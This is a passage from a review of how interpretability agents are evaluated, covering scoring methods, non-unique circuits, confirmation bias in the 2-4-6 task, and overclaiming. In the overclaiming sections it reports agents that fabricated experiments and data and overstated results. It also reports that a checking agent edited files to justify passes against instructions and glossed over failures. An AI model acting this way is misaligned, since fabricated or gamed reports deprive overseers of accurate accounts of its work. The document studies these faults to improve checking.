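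Part of the problem is that the error is divided by the function's mean square, which depends on how far the outputs lie from zero. If every output of this function were 10 higher, a horizontal line at the average output would have an error of 0.08 and pass, even though it doesn't include the drop. FIND gives its functions offsets of up to 30 in either direction, so such cases probably occur. Dividing by the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) would remove this effect, and GPT-4's answer would then narrowly fail with a score of 0.101.

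The formula also gives only a small penalty for missing an exception. Suppose the function is |*x*| and FIND has substituted values near the average over a 20-unit interval, the widest bounded one it uses. An agent that misses the interval has an error of at most about 0.05.

FIND scores string functions much more strictly. It runs the agent's code on ten test strings and requires exact matches, with no partial credit for an output that is one letter off. If the hidden function reverses a word and replaces "a" with "b", code that only reverses the word is correct on "dog" but wrong on "apple", where it returns "elppa" instead of "elppb".

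### Picking the matching example

When the explanation is a description in words, the judge uses it to choose among three input-output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from other functions of the same type. The judge repeats this for ten sets of three pairs.

The agent that noticed only the reversal does well here. "Reverses the word" doesn't quite fit "apple → elppb", but it fits much better than "apple → APPLE" or "apple → appld". This probably explains most of the gap between 23% and 82%, and lucky guesses explain some of it. If the judge could identify the right pair in a fraction *p* of cases and guessed in the rest, the score would be *p* + (1 − *p*)/3, so 82% implies that *p* is 73%.

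The test is also lenient about exceptions. For a capital-city module that returns "undefined" for South America, only two of the ten sets use a South American country, so an agent that never finds the exception can still get eight right. Schwettmann and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 compare the agent's description directly with the true one, but this was even less precise, as GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer.

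FIND's judge is a copy of Vicuna-13B that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. Given the true descriptions, it picked the right pair 95.6% of the time for strings and at least 98% of the time for the simulated modules. Ordinary Vicuna was barely above chance. People recruited online did the same task for some of the modules, using GPT-4's descriptions, and their scores for each function correlated with the judge's at about 0.9. Nobody ran this human check on strings, so the 82% depends on the judge alone. The researchers also trained the judge on descriptions of FIND's own functions, which may have taught it to recognise a function from a vague description.

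### Fixed tags and graded prose

A program can score fixed role tags by checking whether they match the known mechanism's tags, which makes the result easy to reproduce. But the tags leave out much of what a component computes. In AgenticInterpBench, a component that squares numbers and one that cubes them are both tagged as mappers. An agent can also get most of the tags right from the component's type alone.

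A written explanation can specify which power the component computes, but someone has to grade it. In one case, the attention head counted how often each token had appeared so far, but the agent wrongly wrote that it mainly preserved local information at "c" tokens. Khan and colleagues used the lower of their two judges' marks because they considered crediting a false claim about a mechanism worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. This rule also limits the effect of a judge favouring text from its own model family. The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each gave their own backbone slightly higher marks for task descriptions, but they ranked the four backbones in the same order.

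Partial credit makes the averages harder to interpret. Gemini's average of 0.59 for component descriptions could mean that it was half right about almost every component, or that it was fully right about three in five and wrong about the rest.

To validate the judges, two people marked 68 component descriptions and 40 task descriptions without knowing which backbone wrote them. Khan and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

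κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two markers each pass three-quarters of the answers, they will agree 62.5% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.73. For component descriptions, κ was 0.76 between the judges and the people, and 0.83 between the two people. For task descriptions, the corresponding values were 0.80 and 0.96. The judges are accurate enough to compare backbones whose scores differ widely, but a gap as small as the 0.01 between Claude and Gemini on component descriptions is little evidence that one is better.

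All of these methods need a planted answer. Without one, people can choose between two descriptions, as they did for MAIA, or a judge can compare the agent's explanation with a published human one, as in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

### Predicting new behaviour

Pando marks a rule by how well it predicts decisions the agent hasn't seen. Zhong and colleagues also checked which fields the rule names, using

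F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of named fields that belong to the true rule and *R* is the share of the true rule's fields that the agent named. On models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised F1 by 16.8 points but prediction accuracy by only 4.7. A tree of depth 4 uses only four fields but contains 15 questions, so naming the fields is much easier than getting every question right.

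At that depth, prediction accuracy is weak evidence of understanding. The agent with relevance patching got 60.8% of new decisions right, but a nearest-neighbour program, which copies the decision from the most similar example, got 59.0% right without forming any rule.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more extreme case in the scoring of explanations for real SAE features. The website Neuronpedia stores tests in which a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The passages that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. Its accuracy, averaged equally over passages that do and don't activate the feature, was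 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When Chen placed the marks at random on non-activating passages, the rule scored 88.0% and no longer reliably beat the models. The models also seldom followed the shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. So their scores may well reflect real reading, but this can't be established from the scores alone. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the explanation, and checking that the scorer's score drops sharply when it is given an explanation of a different feature.

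### The level of detail

A correct explanation can lose marks for being more or less detailed than the answer key. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network with four inputs. One neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and both replace negative results with zero. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, both neurons return 0. If *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, the first neuron returns 1 and the second returns 0.

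An agent could correctly report either that the two neurons hold the positive part of each difference or that together they record whether the inputs are equal. The second report is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it groups low-level parts and ignores some distinctions between them, yet still predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the grouped parts. If the reference answer is "tests for equality", a judge has to recognize that the arithmetic report describes the same computation. AgenticInterpBench sets the level of detail by tying each reference answer to a line of the original program, but an agent never sees that program and has to guess the level.

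### Can behaviour single out one mechanism?

Two accounts can also pass the test while disagreeing about how a network works. This matters because the agent is supposed to explain the steps the network carries out. It hardly matters for a FIND function, since |*x*| and max(*x*, −*x*) give the same outputs and deserve the same mark.

An invented network decides whether exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on, a function called XOR. One pair of neurons counts the switches that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Another pair has one neuron for "A without B" and one for "B without A", and adds their outputs.

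| Switches on | Counting pair | Either-side pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Both | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The output is half the sum of the two pairs, and the network answers yes if the output exceeds 0.25. Setting either pair to zero leaves every answer unchanged. One researcher could therefore isolate the counting pair, show that it reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and publish it as the mechanism. Another could do the same with the either-side pair.

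In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. A neuron that returns 0 with neither input on, 0.5 with one on and 1 with both on is an OR gate if 0.5 counts as "on" and an AND gate if it counts as "off". The readings of connected neurons have to fit together, but the circuits still had an average of about 536 consistent readings each.

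Searching in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention, gave 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

Planting a mechanism gives researchers one description of the model that they have good reason to believe, but other descriptions may also be true. InterpBench's training ties each component's output to a known step, which must rule out many alternatives, but an agent that found another valid explanation would still lose marks. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that Pando's models follow decision trees internally. Pando's answer key reliably identifies which fields affect a decision, but it doesn't show how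 the network combines them.

### Replies to the non-uniqueness result

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatic one is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. The pragmatic view seems right for many uses, but it gives a marker no reason to prefer the planted account to a rival that predicts equally well.

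Others would tighten the criteria. One option is to prefer the simplest circuit, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a very complex account has little point when the network itself is already a complete causal model. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron justifies dismissing a rival. They consider it more promising to require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. That would reject both published mechanisms in the switch example, since the network uses both pairs.

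The rules for translating activations into an algorithm's steps also need limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even untrained networks matched almost perfectly. Such matches are possible because a translation that flexible can do the computation itself. Allowing only linear translations helps if the network stores its concepts linearly, but researchers don't always know whether it does.

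A different objection is that tiny networks exaggerate the problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked on the others' inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Many differences between circuits therefore came from the search procedure, and counting circuits overstates the number of mechanisms. The marking rule also affected the results, since keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only those the search had chosen, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 points.

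Real models have some of the redundancy in the switch example. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions, such as a *Lion King* riddle whose answer is Scar. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from a question about the film's main character could make the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Across three small language models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, each of which was enough to change the answer. An agent could name either subset and support it with a successful experiment, but would be marked wrong if the answer key listed only the other.

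### Right answers that nobody tested

An agent can also match the answer key without learning anything about the mechanism. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's hypothesis-testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude, and only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. Testing helped, but most of the correct descriptions didn't depend on it. On 31 circuits, Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE, although it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them. It relied on observation alone for 12 and worked out the task for the other four from the examples, without loading the model.

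The examples are evidence about a simple task, but not about what a particular component does. To tell whether the agent tested a claim or just guessed correctly, a grader has to read the log and check whether the agent ran an experiment that would have come out differently if the claim were false.

How well an experiment tests a hypothesis is hard to rate consistently. When two people rated HyVE's planned experiments on this, their agreement was only κ = 0.37, and agreement between the people and the judge models was κ = 0.44. Khan and colleagues therefore left this rating out of the benchmark's official scores. A benchmark could instead ask questions that an agent can't answer just by guessing the function from examples. For instance, it could replace the first MLP layer's activation with one from another input and ask for the new output. An agent that had identified the layer as an "x"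 detector could work this out, but one that had only guessed "running fraction of x" from the examples would have no basis for a prediction.

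## Do agents look for evidence against their own hypotheses?

An agent with a wrong hypothesis can discover its mistake only by running an experiment whose result contradicts the hypothesis. Confirmation bias makes this less likely, because it leads the agent to pick experiments it expects to support its hypothesis, or to read unclear results as support. Psychologists measured this bias in people decades before language models existed, and a recent study used a version of the same experiment to measure it in language models.

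### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned whether each set fitted. They announced a rule when they felt highly confident, and if it was wrong they carried on. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most people first think of a narrower one, such as "add two each time".

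One first-year student found the rule in 17 minutes. The table lists her tests in order and the rule she announced after each group.

| Sets she tried | Did they fit? | Rule she announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Yes | Add two each time |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Yes | The middle number is the mean of the other two |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Yes | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
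| 12 8 4 | No | Add the same number each time |
| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of magnitude |

Her first four sets couldn't have exposed her mistake, because any set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order. She gave up "add two" only after the experimenter told her it was wrong. Her next five sets all had equal steps, and the three rules she drew from them all required equal steps. Her last set, 1 4 9, has steps of 3 and 5. It didn't fit her guess but did fit the hidden rule, which showed that the rule couldn't require equal steps. She then got the answer straight away.

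Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that contradicted the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, an average of 8.0 against 3.7. Even after hearing that a rule was wrong, students chose a next set that fitted it in 16 of 31 cases.

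Ten students found the rule on their second announcement, after the experimenter had rejected their first. An agent studying an ordinary network has no experimenter to reject its wrong hypotheses. Wason noted that people in real life also have no authority to tell them whether a conclusion is right, and can only check it against the evidence.

### When a test that fits the guess is a good test

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that Wason's students were following a sensible strategy in a task that punished it. They called it the positive test strategy, which means trying cases where you expect to find the property you are studying. Whether such a test can prove you wrong depends on how the guess overlaps with the true rule. Suppose the guess is "goes up by two":

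| True rule | The guess is | Tests that can expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only sets that break the guess, such as 1 4 9 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only sets that fit the guess, such as 1 3 5 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Both kinds, such as 1 3 5 or 4 6 2 |

Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error when you don't know which case you are in. Let *t* be the share of all possible inputs that have the property, and suppose the guess covers about the same share. Then

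*P*(a fitting test exposes the error) ≈ ((1 − *t*)/*t*) × *P*(a breaking test exposes the error).

If the property is rare, testing a word that fits the hypothesis is much more likely to expose an error than testing one that doesn't. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 1% of words, and a hypothesis also picks out 1% of words but is right about only half of them. A word that fits the hypothesis has a 1 in 2 chance of exposing the error, compared with about 1 in 198 for a random word that doesn't fit. Many neurons and SAE features are active on only a small share of text, so an agent that mostly tests inputs it expects to activate them may be using its experiments well.

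The argument fails when the guess is much narrower than the truth. "Goes up by two" covers a tiny fraction of all sets of three numbers, while "increasing" covers about a sixth of them. Some planted targets have the same structure. If a FIND module responds to winter sports or plants, the guess "winter sports" is too narrow, and testing more winter sports can't refute it. By contrast, if a module gives a country's capital unless the country is in Asia, the guess "gives the capital" is too broad, and testing more countries will refute it once one of them is in Asia.

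This difference also helps explain SAIA's results on image recognisers with two planted attributes. SAIA did much better when a recogniser needed both attributes than when either was enough. An answer that names only one attribute is too broad in the first case and too narrow in the second.

Random inputs are a poor way to look for cases that a guess doesn't cover. Wason's students could have done much better by taking a set of numbers that fit the rule and changing it just enough that it no longer matched their guess. Replacing the leash in a picture of a dog is the same kind of experiment.

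### Language models play the game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so they report results for eleven "models". Each game began with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. For 45 turns, the model alternated between stating a guess and testing a new set of numbers. It learned whether each set fitted the rule, but never whether a guess was right.

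The 80 games used 16 hidden rules in groups of four. Each opening set fitted all four rules in its group, so the model couldn't identify the hidden rule without testing. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3".

To measure confirmation bias, Jhaveri and colleagues had another model turn each guess into a short Python function, then ran the function on the next test to see whether the test fitted the guess. They divided the number of tests that broke the current guess by the number that fitted it. A ratio below 1 means the model being studied mostly tested sets that fitted its guess. A person checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with 197.

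In these games, the ratio was below 1 in every run. The share of rules found ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt designed to reduce the bias. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini found 73%, although its first guess was right only 9% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Runs with higher ratios tended to have higher success, and the correlation was statistically significant both with and without reasoning. But each point in the correlation is one model with one prompt, so part of it could reflect more capable models being better at everything. The comparison between the two modes of Qwen3 points the other way:

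| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning made all three models more successful, even though they less often tested sets that didn't fit their guesses. The improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better guesses from the same answers. The ratio also doesn't distinguish attempts to refute a guess from mistakes in applying it. A model that guesses "all prime" and then tests 2, 4, 35 may be doing either.

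### Prompts borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. One, called Think-in-Opposites, has the model pick a feature of the example and test a set with the opposite feature. If the opening set is 12, −36, −36 and the model picks the fact that the last two numbers are equal, it should try a set where they differ.

The other prompt, Dual-Goal, asks the model to describe two rules, one for sets that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other sets, called MED. Klayman and Ha discussed an earlier study that gave this version to people. Participants made even fewer tests that they expected to fail, but they solved the task much more often. They treated MED as a rule of its own and looked for examples of it, so their ordinary strategy led them to test sets outside their first guess.

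The average success rates were:

| | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five runs without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The study's main reported improvement, from 42% to 56%, is an average over both prompts for the runs with reasoning, where the ratio also rose. Without reasoning, neither prompt changed the ratio significantly, and Dual-Goal reduced success. A model that has to answer in a single line probably has little room to work out the opposite of its guess.

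A higher ratio didn't always help. In a separate experiment, three Qwen3 models received a list of 12 equally likely rules and had four tests to find the right one. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues think the task was too easy for the strategy to matter much. Another possible reason is that when the candidates are listed, the best test is the one that rules out the most of them, whether or not it fits the current guess. Across the whole experiment, the ratio and success still had a rank correlation of 0.34.

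The researchers also trained models to do this without the special prompt. They collected the tests and reasoning that a model produced under Think-in-Opposites, then fine-tuned a model to produce the same text under the ordinary prompt. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own output, went from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B, trained on the larger model's output, went from 21% to 59%. It reached 44% when the larger model's output came from the ordinary prompt, so more than half of the gain came from learning from a larger model.

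Some of the training carried over to a different puzzle, in which the model has to work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, while Qwen3-8B's hardly changed. In competition mathematics, the trained 8B model solved 60% of the problems in one set after up to five retries, compared with 33% for the original, while the 32B model's gains were too small to be significant. The mathematics test resembles hypothesis testing less closely, because the model is told that its answer is wrong before each retry.

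### MAIA and the underwater picture

Interpretability agents show the same bias in a less controlled setting. MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples, and gives an example of both. MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the exemplars. It then based an overly specific label on that one picture and ran no more tests. More underwater pictures would probably have supported the label, so the useful test was a similar picture set on land, which could have shown that the water didn't matter.

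MAIA's instructions were inconsistent about looking for evidence against its own hypotheses. After each experiment, MAIA had to propose several hypotheses, some general and some specific, and test them all. But it was supposed to update them only after a higher score, which may have made a single record-breaking image seem more important than it was.

MAIA's main countermeasure is its description tool, a fresh copy of GPT-4V that isn't given the current hypotheses. Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron responds to bow ties, and the highlighted region of a picture shows a collar with a blurred shape below it. MAIA might describe the shape as a bow tie because that fits the hypothesis. The fresh copy might report just a collar.

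The description tool protects only the reading of a result. MAIA still chooses which pictures to make, so it can make twenty pictures of bow ties and get an unbiased description of each. MAIA also decides when to use the tool, and MIT CSAIL observed it doing so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the pictures were complicated. An agent whose hypothesis seems to be working is at greater risk of confirmation bias and has less reason to use the tool. MIT CSAIL tested MAIA without its exemplars, without its image generator and with a better generator, but never without the description tool, so how much the tool helps is unknown.

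MAIA seems to have been more careful when the rival explanation was in its prompt. In the experiment on dog breeds, the prompt included a warning that a neuron might respond to a breed only in certain settings, and an instruction to reject the neuron if MAIA was unsure. MAIA often tried all four breeds against different backgrounds. If the exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the background mattered. But this task was easier than describing an unknown neuron, because MAIA only had to choose between two verdicts and had been told what kind of mistake to look for.

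### Stopping too soon

Wason's unsuccessful students stopped testing sooner than the successful ones, and the agents in FIND often stopped very soon. Schwettmann and colleagues found that both Llama-2 agents ran the function and read the results an average of 1.4 times before giving a final answer, compared with 2.1 times for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for GPT-4. The agents chose when to stop, and the prompt for the concept modules encouraged them to run many tests.

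An agent can submit many inputs at once, so these figures don't measure how much data it saw. GPT-4, for example, tested 101 numbers in a single batch when it studied the tanh function. The figures do give an upper limit on how often an agent could use the results of one experiment to design another. The Llama-2 agents averaged 1.4, so they seldom did this.

The human experts who used MAIA's tools typically ran more experiments, with a median of seven interactions per neuron. They ran more on harder neurons, up to 39. Vision neurons and FIND functions are different targets, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but always stopping after two or four rounds would clearly have been too early for some of those neurons.

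The FIND agents also searched too narrowly. They usually started with common words, which rarely reveal a very specific concept. If one common word in 500 relates to arachnids, an agent that tries 30 at random has about a 6% chance of finding one. An agent that finds none has no high score to build on, so confirmation bias isn't yet the problem.

Schwettmann and colleagues gave agents ten words to start with, two related to the concept and eight unrelated. GPT-4's success on concept modules rose from 56% to 89%, and GPT-3.5's from 39% to 88%. With this help, GPT-3.5 nearly matched GPT-4, which suggests that both had mostly struggled to find anything the module responded to.

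Once an agent has a hypothesis, testing words that don't fit it helps only if a rival hypothesis predicts a high score for them. In the road-transport investigation, GPT-4's last batch contained two words that fitted its guess and three, including "helicopter", that didn't. Wason's measure gives this batch a ratio of 1.5, higher than any model's overall ratio in the 45-turn number games. But all three words would have scored low whether the module responded only to road vehicles or to everything connected with roads.

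## Do agents claim more than their experiments show?

An agent overclaims when its conclusion is stronger or broader than its experiments support. It might report an experiment it never ran, present a correlation as a cause, generalise from a few inputs, or state more confidence than its track record justifies. An agent that runs only two tests is not overclaiming if it says it ran only two.

### Four kinds of overclaim

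*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes agents that reported ablation studies their code didn't contain. Another agent proposed a circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It had to validate the circuit, but its validation code never ran the model and only checked that the chosen components were on the list of available components. In Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an agent that couldn't download a dataset decided to draw a chart of the trend it expected. The Llama-2 agents in FIND also invented data, but theirs was easier to spot because no working code surrounded it.

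Tan also found agents that described a check as causal validation when it wasn't causal. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a related mistake when studying an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, treating signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it. Pando's models show why this is unsafe, since they represent a car's colour whether or not it affects their decision. People also overstate their results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of claims in interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and found claims that went further than the evidence. It attributes this to the field's loose vocabulary and warns against concluding that the findings are untrustworthy. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgements, so the comparison also depends on a language model.

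*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of agents generalising from too little evidence. One agent, studying how a model handles instructions in several languages, reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it were an average over all the tasks, when it came from the translation task alone. Another, studying how a model completes acronyms, calculated its main measure on the first 20 examples without saying so. It got 0.66, and a rerun on the full dataset gave 0.72. The shortcut made the circuit look slightly worse, so it was probably carelessness rather than an attempt to flatter the result.

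The clearest case of misplaced confidence comes from an agent working on indirect object identification. A good circuit, run alone, should keep most of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The agent's circuit kept −4.2% of it, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent concluded that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. The circuit for this task is well known, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was remembering the published conclusion.

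Most of these cases are anecdotes. Tan and Goodfire give no rates, and they worked with models from 2025. Goodfire expects many of the faults to disappear as models improve.

### Correct answers that hide an untested claim

In the comparison with HyVE described earlier, Claude Code often left its claims untested. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same information, but Claude Code had no fixed workflow and ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the 31 circuits. Khan and colleagues still scored both agents at 0.767 for describing the overall task.

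At that rate, about 24 of Claude Code's task descriptions were correct. At most 15 of these came from cases with an intervention, so at least eight or nine correct descriptions had no causal test. HyVE did better on the components themselves, which are harder to infer from the examples.

An agent can describe a transformer's mechanism correctly without having tested it. Suppose two transformers both compute the running fraction of "x" tokens, each using one MLP layer and one attention head. In the first, the MLP layer marks every "x" with a 1 and the head averages the marks. In the second, the MLP layer marks every token that isn't "x", the head averages those marks, and the final step subtracts the average from 1. Their outputs are identical, so an agent that reads only input-output examples will probably describe both as the first kind and be right about one of them by luck. The agent could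 tell them apart by setting all the marks to zero, which would make the first transformer output 0 and the second output 1.

Readers can check an agent's guesses about a planted circuit against the answer key, but for an ordinary network the experiments are their only evidence of whether a guess is right. Claude Code's guesses would do little harm if it labelled them as guesses. Khan and colleagues want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to human reviewers.

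### Checking the report against the code

Finding an untested claim requires reading the code as well as the report. Goodfire sometimes gives this job to a second agent, which criticises the first agent's work. Bai and colleagues built a more systematic checker, MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code. It takes the research plan, report, code, data and a guide to the code, and applies 23 yes-or-no checks in three groups.

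The coherence checks test whether the code carried out the plan and whether the conclusions match the recorded results. They also cover effect sizes and whether the report gives error bars or a statistical test.

To check reproducibility, MechEvalAgent runs the code block by block. A fresh session then repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%.

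To test generalisation, an agent gets up to three tries to find another model or a new input on which the finding holds. This is a weak test because one success is enough to pass.

Bai and colleagues tried MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half exploring open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any run.

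| Problem | Share of the 30 projects |
|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty for the main results | 80% |
| Some code failed to run | 73% |
| Some code didn't correctly do the computation described | 67% |
| Repeated results differed by more than 5% | 37% |
| Part of the plan was missing from the code | 23% |
| Key choices or conclusions lacked justification | 23% |
| Conclusions contradicted the recorded results | 3% |

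The code failures are less serious than they look, because agents often hit an error early and fixed it in the next block. Only one project, the circuit with −4.2%, drew a conclusion that its own results contradicted. Projects much more often failed to indicate how uncertain their results were. All 20 agent-written projects failed that check, compared with four of the ten human ones.

Across the whole checklist, the human projects passed 79% of the checks, only slightly more than the agents' projects, which passed about 75%. One human project, on removing concepts from language models, had no code for two of the analyses in its paper. Another included a notebook file that wouldn't open. Readers can't check experiments whose code is missing, though the experiments may still have been run.

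### The 51 extra issues

Three of the study's authors also evaluated the projects, one person per project, using the same checklist. They took 2.2 hours on average and found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the human reviewers missed, including the acronym agent's use of only 20 examples. It typically took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human one.

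It also corrected a mistake by the human reviewer, who had criticised one agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The code showed that the agent would switch only if the first model failed to load.

The figure of 51 probably overstates how many serious problems the reviewers missed. MechEvalAgent had three attempts at each project, while the reviewer had one. MechEvalAgent and the reviewers also disagreed most about redundant code. MechEvalAgent flagged blocks that an agent had copied to run on different inputs, and the reviewers usually didn't. They agreed on this check in only 30–40% of projects, so up to about 20 of the extra issues may concern copied code rather than false claims.

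With access to the code, MechEvalAgent agreed with the reviewers on 81% of the reproducibility checks. A version that could read only the final report agreed on 26%, mostly because it gave failing marks to projects it had no way to check. On coherence, agreement fell only from 89% to 85%, since missing error bars are visible in the report.

### Mistakes by the checking agent

MechEvalAgent missed 20 issues that the reviewers found. One involved the +0.13 that came from a single task. The code ran and the number was real, so the reviewer had to notice that the sentence reporting it described a different quantity.

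The checker also had some of the faults it was checking for. In early runs it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and tracked every change. When told to rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only selected functions or changed its copy without saying so. When testing whether a finding held in another model, it sometimes checked only a very general version of the finding, such as whether early layers played a similar role. The reviewers considered this insufficient.

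Bai and colleagues noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to justify a pass. This is a good reason to count a check as failed if it fails in any of three runs, even though that rule also produces more false alarms.

### Measuring confidence

A checker can test a single conclusion against its evidence, but measuring calibration requires many answers. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers ask the agent to state its confidence in every answer, group the answers by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct.

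*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) did this with agents that answer questions. The task wasn't interpretability, but the method would be the same. Here are the results for Anthropic's Fable 5:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 1 | 40.0% | 100% | 60.0 |
| 60–79 | 5 | 71.2% | 80.0% | 8.8 |
| 80–89 | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% | 21.2 |
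| 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 0.3 |

The expected calibration error weights each gap by the number of answers:

(1 × 60.0 + 5 × 8.8 + 20 × 21.2 + 97 × 0.3) / 123 = 4.5 points.

This is a good score, though the agent was overconfident in the 80–89 group. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers in the top confidence group. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were right, a calibration error of 15.6 points.

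Fable 5 got 110 of the 123 questions right, so it could have had almost no calibration error by stating 89% confidence every time, but that wouldn't help anyone find the 13 wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means that the confidence is useless for telling them apart.

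*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%, so the score penalises both faults.

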